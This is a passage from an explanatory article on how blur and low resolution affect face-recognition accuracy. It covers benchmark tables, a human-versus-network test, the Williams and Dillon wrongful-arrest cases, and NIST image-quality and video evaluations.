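| AdaFace | 95.1 / 96.7 | 95.7 / 94.3 | 93.9 / 90.0 | 95.1 / 94.8 |
| TransFace | 96.3 / 97.6 | 95.7 / 95.2 | 92.4 / 91.6 | 93.3 / 96.2 |

All four networks do well with sharp probes, but only the two newest, AdaFace and TransFace, keep their accuracy when the probes are degraded. FaceNet falls to chance at the reduced size, probably because it often ranks a stranger first even when the right person is in the gallery, which makes those searches look the same as searches where the person is absent. Most of the women's percentages fit a test of 164 searches, so a difference of a point or two between AdaFace and TransFace is not meaningful. The gap between these two and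 ArcFace on degraded probes is far too large to be due to chance.

The comparison with a match threshold is less convincing. On clean probes of African-American men, Bhatta and colleagues report 71.4 percent accuracy for a threshold and 97.7 percent for their method, both with AdaFace. They set the threshold to allow one false identification in 10,000. If that meant one in 10,000 searches, nearly all the errors would be misses, and the threshold would, implausibly, have rejected clean mugshots of more than half of the enrolled men. Blur should also have caused more misses, but the threshold's accuracy was slightly higher on blurred probes, at 72.5 percent. The threshold was probably too low, perhaps because it allowed one false match in 10,000 comparisons instead of searches.

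Even a 95 percent accurate classifier leaves many wrong candidates if few of the people searched for are enrolled in the gallery. If one probe in ten showed an enrolled person, and the classifier were right 95 percent of the time whether or not the person was enrolled, about 32 percent of the candidates it marked as genuine would be the wrong person. Bhatta and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each demographic group and each kind of degradation, so an investigator would have to judge how a probe is degraded before choosing one.

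*Peepers & Pixels* describes a real search that shows the pattern the method is meant to detect. The search was part of the evidence in Williams v. City of Detroit, which concerned the first publicly reported wrongful arrest after a false face-recognition match. One program searched a gallery of about 49 million images and ranked Williams's expired driving licence ninth among 243 candidates. His current licence was also in the gallery but was not on the list. An expert report rated the probe image as poor, but the study does not attribute the error to image quality, so the case is evidence about ranking rather than blur.

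### People checking low-resolution faces

Police guidelines rely on a human examiner to reject wrong candidates. *Peepers & Pixels* tested how well people can do this by showing 100 untrained students and university employees 320 pairs of mugshots, each with one sharp and one reduced photograph. An ArcFace network had selected difficult pairs, either same-person pairs with low scores or different-person pairs with high ones. Participants had 15 seconds to answer "yes", "probably yes", "unsure", "probably not" or "no". The study then ran ArcFace on the same pairs with a match threshold of 0.356.

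| Distance between the eyes | People: correct | People: certainty | ArcFace: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 px | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 px | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 px | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 px | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 px | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

At 10 pixels, people were right about half the time but almost as certain as at 30 pixels. Answering "unsure" or running out of time counted as wrong, so a score below 50 percent doesn't mean that people chose the wrong answer more often than the right one. Still, an untrained reviewer would add little protection at this size. In a crop with ArcFace's proportions, the 28-pixel probes that caused so many false identifications in MORPH would have eyes about 9 pixels apart.

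The percentages for ArcFace at 5 pixels mean that it accepted 6 of the 32 same-person pairs and 21 of the 32 different-person pairs, which is odd. Lost detail should lower same-person scores, but in the MORPH study, shrinking a probe hardly affected its scores against strangers in sharp photographs. With so few pairs and no explanation for the 21 false matches, the claim that people outperform the network at this size needs another test.

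Professional examiners may do better, at least on good images. In an experiment that *Peepers & Pixels* cites, forensic experts were right 94 to 99 percent of the time with the best surveillance images, but only 45 to 54 percent with the worst.

### The Dillon lawsuit

A lawsuit filed in Florida in 2026 alleges that police ran a face-recognition search with a poor-quality image, which led to a wrongful arrest. In 2023, an unknown man tried to lure a girl out of a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man as a Child* (2026) reports the complaint's claim that an officer used a phone to photograph the security footage on a screen. The complaint describes the suspect's image as low-resolution, with the face partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A search with these photographs returned Robert Dillon, who lived about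 300 miles away. Police arrested him in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after his lawyer produced evidence that he had been at work on the day of the incident.

The complaint also makes the general claim that lower-quality images degrade the system's ability to produce a reliable template, as quoted in WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026). It gives a second possible cause of the misidentification, which is that the real suspect may not have been in the database. These are the plaintiff's allegations, not a court's findings, and the sheriff's office in Jacksonville declined to comment because of the lawsuit.

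The police report described Dillon as a 93 percent match. A similarity score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person, because that probability also depends on the size of the gallery and whether the right person is in it. A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photograph out of a line-up. This was weaker confirmation than it seems, because the search had selected Dillon for looking like the suspect.

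### Screening out poor photographs

An agency could refuse to search with a probe that is too degraded. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* describes a test of how well software that scores image quality can detect such photographs. NIST compares webcam photographs from border crossings with good visa-style photographs of the same people, using 15 accurate recognition programs and a match threshold that rejects 1 percent of the pairs. The quality software then scores each webcam photograph, and NIST discards the lowest-scoring 1 or 5 percent. If the scores were perfect, discarding 1 percent would remove every false rejection, but some photographs that fail to match receive good scores. The software also finds the very worst images more reliably than the moderately poor ones.

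Blur is easier to compare between photographs if it is divided by the distance between the eyes. Yang (2025), in *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)*, uses this ratio:

B = s / (distance between the eyes)

In Yang's preliminary results, same-person scores fell as B rose from 0 to 0.04. In a 112-pixel crop with eyes 35 pixels apart, a B of 0.04 is a blur width of 1.4 pixels. A 5-pixel blur on the MORPH probes would have a B of about 0.07 if the faces had the same proportions and the images were 224 pixels wide. Scores therefore seem to start falling well before searches break down, which would give an operator some warning. Yang's study doesn't show when decisions flip, so it doesn't supply a cutoff for B.

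Screening only for blur would miss other problems. In a NIST presentation on image quality, Grother (2021) gives overexposure as an example of a defect that causes false matches. In a later presentation, Grother lists very poor quality among the main remaining causes of false rejections, along with long-term ageing, injury and photographs of children.

### Real footage

Real video contains most of these defects at once. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) lists turned heads, distance, old cameras, heavy compression and motion blur among the difficulties of video. In 2024, NIST tested 31 programs from 11 developers, using some footage from its 2015 test. The table gives the share of enrolled people that the best program missed at a match threshold that produced the stated number of false positives.

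| Footage | People in the gallery | False positives | Missed, 2015 | Missed, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Video journalism | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The improvement shows that many of the failures in 2015 were due to the software rather than a lack of information in the footage. Tests with synthetic noise can't show how a program copes with the mixture of defects a particular camera produces, and tests on single photographs don't show the benefit of choosing the clearest frames of a video.

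The results don't show why the remaining people were missed, because NIST counts a miss whenever a program fails to return the right person above the threshold, whether it never found the face or computed a poor embedding. Hom and colleagues attribute the high rate for video journalism to turned heads and uncontrolled gallery photographs, but they can't change one and keep the other fixed with this footage.

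Distance affects face images in several ways at once. A more distant face covers fewer pixels unless the lens makes up for it, and the light passes through more air. In NIST's long-range test, with cooperative subjects, a gallery of 48,000 and a 1 percent false alarm rate, programs could still recognise people at 300 metres in strong air turbulence, but accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres and beyond. NIST recorded videos with low and high turbulence at each distance, which partly separates the effects of distance and turbulence. With synthetic blur, a tester can change s alone.

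Real footage also has no clean original. A tester who adds noise to a clean image knows the exact σ and can compute the similarity c between the clean and degraded embeddings, but neither value is available for a frame from a security camera. One solution is to film people with a good and a poor camera simultaneously, so that both recordings have the same pose, expression and lighting. According to InsightFace, a developer of face-recognition software, paired low- and high-resolution images of the same person are scarce, so researchers commonly shrink sharp photographs instead. A network trained on these images can do well on artificial tests and still fail on images with the blur, noise and compression of real cameras.
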